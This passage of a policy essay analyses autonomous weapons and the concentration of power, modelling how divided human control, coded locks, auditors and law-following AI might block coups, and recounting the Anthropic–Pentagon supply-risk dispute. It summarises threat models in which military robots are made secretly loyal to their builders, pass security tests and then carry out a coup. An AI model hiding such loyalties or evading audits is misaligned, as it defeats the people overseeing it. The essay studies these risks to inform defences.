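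Technicians can refuse too, and one of them may be able to disable hundreds of weapons, which no infantryman could do. They may also demand something in return for their loyalty. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models how security agents who keep opponents from organising can gain political influence at the ruler's expense, and technicians could presumably do the same. But they would be easier to watch than an army because there are fewer of them. They also work far from the protesters. A programmer who maintains a database of faces may never learn which of those people a drone attacked, whereas people in Beijing talked to the soldiers through the sides of their lorries.

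On balance, relying on technicians makes repression with autonomous weapons less secure than rulers might hope, but it doesn't replace the check that soldiers' reluctance provides. Designers could also build weapons that won't execute unlawful orders, but a ruler who writes the laws and employs the designers could legalize the orders or have the safeguard removed.

### Should democracies abstain?

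If democracies give up autonomous weapons and autocracies do not, democracies may lose wars to governments that don't respect human rights. Autocrats may also want the weapons more, because they often distrust their own armies. People in a defeated democracy could end up living under an autocracy, so anyone arguing from human rights has to consider military strength.

How much a country weakens its defense by abstaining from autonomous weapons depends on which uses it gives up. Banning them in policing would make almost no difference against a foreign army. The ICRC's proposals would still permit autonomous attacks on objects such as missiles, tanks and radars, within limits, but their ban on targeting people would weaken its defense more. Under heavy jamming, an army that needed a person to choose each enemy soldier might lose ground to one that let its drones find and choose their own targets,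 and the war in Ukraine suggests that infantry would be a large share of those targets. A government facing invasion could reasonably hesitate over the ban on targeting people and accept the other restrictions.

Building the weapons has drawbacks for democracies as well. Designs spread through sales, capture and copying. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia ran on computers made by Nvidia, an American company. If many democracies buy armed machines that select people as targets, the price will probably fall for everyone, including governments that see their own population as their main enemy. Abstaining would slow this only a little if China and Russia continued to export.

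Democracies can also change. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. After Anthropic refused to support fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the company designated a "supply chain risk". Its competitor OpenAI accepted a contract for "any lawful use", a term that would no longer protect people if the law stopped doing so.

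Human Rights Watch campaigns against these weapons and describes the memo as a military change, so the memo is not evidence that Washington plans to use them at home. But a government that expects to leave office will hand its arsenal to a successor it did not choose. Before it buys machines that can identify and shoot people, it would be sensible for it to ask what the worst plausible successor could do with them, and promising that a human will always be in control doesn't settle that question.

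## Does dividing control among many people limit the concentration of power?

A government can keep a promise of human control by putting a single person in control. If the worry is what that person might do, one remedy is to require many people to agree before armed machines can act, so that any of them can refuse.

### Why coups need so many people

Anyone who has seized a country by force has needed soldiers to occupy the ministries, officers to pass on orders, and officials to keep the government running the next day. Some of them may refuse, as officers did in Moscow and Beijing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies.

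In one scenario, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that person. In another, the people who build military robots make them secretly loyal to their builders, and the robots pass security tests before carrying out a coup. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover. The plotters may therefore work for a company and try to overthrow an elected government.

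Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised a similar concern in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder, he accepts that fully autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracy, but worries that there may be too few "fingers on the button", letting a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to software in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

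Nobody has yet staged a coup with autonomous weapons, and plotters would still need technicians to maintain them. The practical question is how much protection a country loses if a plot needs two people instead of twenty.

### What is each extra person worth?

Suppose an order can go ahead only if *n* people all cooperate, and each of them refuses an unlawful order with probability *p*, independently of the others. One refusal is enough to block the order, so the chance of blocking it is

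$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an order needs everyone's cooperation and each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that it is blocked is about 10% with two people, 64% with twenty and more than 99% with a hundred. A plot that needs many people is therefore risky for the plotters even if almost everyone is obedient.

But people's refusals are rarely independent. Suppose that in nine crises out of ten the ruler persuades everyone that the order is justified, and in the tenth each person has a 50% chance of refusing. Each person still refuses 5% of the time on average, but twenty people now block the order only about 10% of the time, and two people block it 7.5% of the time. The other eighteen add very little because the ruler persuades everyone in the same nine crises.

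A ruler who picks the twenty people can get much the same result through promotions and loyalty tests. If these lower each person's chance of refusing an unlawful order to 0.5%, the twenty together block about 10% of such orders, no more than two ordinary people would.

The formula also assumes that everyone in the chain is necessary. The general who refused to lead his army into Beijing wasn't necessary, because his superiors replaced him. If each of twenty ordinary people has one stand-in who is equally likely to refuse, the order fails only when somebody and their stand-in both refuse, and the chance of blocking it falls from 64% to about 5%.

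People sometimes refuse lawful orders too, because they misunderstand or disagree with them. The table assumes that each person refuses 1% of lawful orders.

| Arrangement | Unlawful orders blocked | Lawful orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people who each refuse 5% of unlawful orders | 10% | 2% |
| 20 people who each refuse 5% | 64% | 18% |
| The same 20, but blocking takes two refusals | 26% | 2% |
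| 5 people who each refuse 20% | 67% | 5% |

Five people who each refuse one unlawful order in five are slightly more likely to block an unlawful order than twenty who each refuse one in twenty, and they block far fewer lawful orders. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that an army may gain more from teaching people to recognise unlawful orders, and protecting those who refuse them, than from requiring more people to approve each order.

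### Keys and coded locks

Nuclear forces have the most developed system for dividing control. Launching an American Minuteman missile normally takes four officers, two in each of two underground control centres. Under the two-person rule, neither officer in a pair can launch alone, which guards against one rogue officer. In the 1960s the United States also began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, coded locks that keep a rogue unit or a thief from arming a weapon without a code from someone higher up.

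The United States divides the ability to launch nuclear weapons among several people, but the president can order a strike without anyone's approval. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him, which removed someone who might have refused to launch.

Armed forces may also weaken a lock that could slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the unlock code for Minuteman missiles had been set to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it.

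A similar arrangement for drones could separate deployment from targeting. A drone would not arm until it had checked two digital signatures, one from the commander who deploys it and one from an office that approves the targets. A mutinous general could then not send the army's drones against parliament without that office's help. But if the president can dismiss both signatories, their refusals are unlikely to be independent. Nuclear crews have also never launched missiles in war, whereas a targeting office might receive hundreds of requests a day and start to sign them without much thought.

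A keyholder outside the executive would be more independent. Germany's parliament must approve armed missions abroad, though in an emergency the government can seek approval afterwards. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to withdraw forces after 60 days of hostilities unless Congress authorises them to stay, but a coup could be over within a day. Courts are slow too, and they depend on officials to carry out their orders. If the machines that control the streets accept only the president's code, a judge's ruling may have no effect on them. A country could give legislators or judges their own code for armed machines used at home, where a few hours' delay is usually easier to accept than in air defence.

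### Can auditors or the software itself refuse?

Digital signatures offer no protection if someone has altered the program that checks them. Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to audit AI systems for secret loyalties. Testing alone is not enough, because if a hidden loyalty appears in one situation in a million, 100,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Auditors would also need to see the code, the training data and a record of who changed them, and to confirm that the army is using the version they examined. If the defence secretary can dismiss an auditor, the auditor is likely to be hand-picked too.

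Designers could also build machines that refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building AI agents that obey core laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, even when the people directing them order otherwise. They call agents that would break the law out of loyalty "AI henchmen". Soldiers already have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, so an army that replaced them with AI henchmen would lose that safeguard.

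A program that refused 95% of unlawful orders would block more of them than the twenty people who block 64%. But ten thousand drones running that program count as one person in the model, because they all make the same mistake. If the program accepts an unlawful order, every drone obeys, and if it rejects a lawful one, the whole fleet stops in the middle of a battle.

The law may also be unclear in a crisis. Two people may both claim to be president, or a captured court may approve the emergency decree. In such cases, whoever trained the program has largely decided in advance which side the drones will obey.

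Law-following software is most promising against blatantly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot legislators, and as an addition to human keyholders. If the software caught 80% of unlawful orders and the twenty keyholders as a group caught 64%, independently of the software, about 7% would get past both.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government also needs suppliers, and they can refuse its terms, as Anthropic did in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's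 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", but wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough and that proper guardrails did not yet exist. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, he pointed to the "basic unpredictability" of today's models. The worry that too few people would control such weapons appears in the January essay, but it was not the main reason Anthropic gave the Pentagon.

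On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to accept, or the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with Anthropic.

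Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She saw further evidence of retaliation in an email to Amodei from the official who had called Anthropic a hostile party. The official wrote the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close here".

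On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, which would not include a contractor who openly enforces restrictions.

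The majority took wrongful refusals seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). He saw this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. Amodei also argued from unpredictability, but for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

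On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). As of 20 November, Morse expected the full court to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force until a court rules otherwise.

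### How strong a check is a supplier?

Anthropic had little power over Claude once the Pentagon was using it. According to Lin's order, the company could not see the military's prompts and could not alter or shut down a deployed model. Its two restrictions on how the military could use Claude were only contract terms. If an officer had used Claude to select and attack targets without a human, Anthropic might never have found out. The appeals court pointed out that the company still shapes each new version through training, but the Pentagon can test a new version before accepting it.

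The refusal therefore mattered mainly when the two sides negotiated terms, and by then the Pentagon had alternatives, such as OpenAI. If four suppliers could do the same work and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of all four refusing would be only about 6%. A refusal can still delay the government, since the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. That delay might stop a plotter who had to act quickly, but not a government that could wait.

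Punishing one supplier may also make the others less likely to refuse. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument about American companies in general. The ruling might also discourage law-following weapons, because a supplier that trains a drone to refuse certain orders limits what the drone will do for the Pentagon.

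Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This prevents one company's secret loyalty from giving anyone control of the whole force, but it also makes each company easier to replace. Any company can block a plot that needs every company's drones, but if one fleet is enough, the plotters need only one company to cooperate.

### Should an unelected company decide?

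Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the military's destiny. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally.

The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues that a company should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because officials answer to voters and companies answer to their owners.

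This is a good objection to letting a company intervene in an operation. Soldiers could die if a supplier withdrew a system during a battle, and voters could not remove the executive responsible. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. If so, the company would have had a say in some operations, though only those that its contract otherwise ruled out. Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other role. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

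The objection is much weaker when a company says in advance what it will not sell. Lin and Amodei both said that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The people whose refusal can stop a coup, such as soldiers who won't shoot at parliament, don't need to be elected either.

But the soldier can appeal to the law, while Anthropic refused some uses that may have been lawful. On surveillance, Amodei answered that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. That may be true, but legislators should be the ones to fix it. Amodei conceded in an interview reported by Fortune that it is not tenable in the long run for a private company to decide these issues and that Congress has to set the limits.

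A supplier's refusal is therefore an acceptable stopgap but a poor permanent arrangement. A company on which the whole army depended would itself share control over the use of lethal force, and Amodei's essay counts AI companies among those who might misuse such power.

### Dividing the weapons among states

If one country had a drone army that could defeat every other army, nothing abroad would restrain its government. Amodei's February statement supports arming democracies with AI for roughly this reason, so that they can defend themselves and defeat autocratic adversaries. If several rival countries had drone armies, they might deter one another, as nuclear powers have.

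A balance of power between states does little to protect people from their own government. American weapons helped deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but they did not keep Soviet tanks out of Budapest in 1956 or Prague in 1968.

The formula for the chance that at least one person refuses also gives the chance that at least one ruler abuses these weapons. If each state with autonomous forces had a 2% chance per year of a ruler turning them on the population, the chance of this happening somewhere in a given year would be about 10% with five such states and about 55% with forty. Although a single refusal can prevent the harm within one force, each additional state adds a ruler who could cause it. The real risks are unknown and would not be independent, but spreading the weapons to more governments is a bad way to protect people from government abuse.

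States could instead share control of the same weapons. Around 1960, American Thor missiles stationed in Britain could be used only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. Drones could similarly require a code from an ally, at least for use against civilians at home. A country that fears invasion would hesitate to let an ally switch off its defences, so its drones would have to work against foreign forces without the ally's code. They would then need a reliable way to distinguish foreign forces from civilians at home.

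### What division costs inside a force

If twenty people approve an order one after another and each takes 30 seconds, the army waits ten minutes. That is far too slow against a missile that arrives in ten seconds. Asking everyone at once cuts the wait to the time the slowest person needs, which may still be too long.

Armies can avoid most of this delay by dividing control of a few major decisions among many people and leaving individual shots to a smaller group. Sending armed drones into a domestic city and replacing the drones' software are good candidates for divided control, because a coup would probably require at least one of them and neither is often urgent.

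An enemy could also try to kill the keyholders or cut off their communications, so the army would want stand-ins. But stand-ins make it easier to get around a keyholder's refusal. The army could reduce this problem by letting stand-ins act only when the original keyholder is out of contact, not when that keyholder has refused.

Splitting a task can also mean that nobody understands all of it. The office that deploys the drones may know where they are going but not whom they will attack, while the targeting office may know the targets' names but not that they will be in a crowd. Both offices can then approve an unlawful attack in good faith, much as the tester and the commander did with the drone that misidentified irrigation pipes as launch tubes.

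Plotters can get around divided control by deceiving the keyholders. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, many soldiers said that their officers had told them it was a training exercise. People who don't recognise an unlawful order have no reason to refuse it, however many of them there are. Keyholders may also check less carefully because they trust the others to object. If that reduces each person's chance of refusing from 5% to 0.5%, twenty keyholders give no more protection than two who check carefully.

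An army could divide authority among several keyholders and still show each of them the full plan. For an attack on a foreign enemy, telling twenty people may create too great a risk of leaks. But a leak about armed drones heading for the country's own parliament would usually do less harm, and it might stop the coup.
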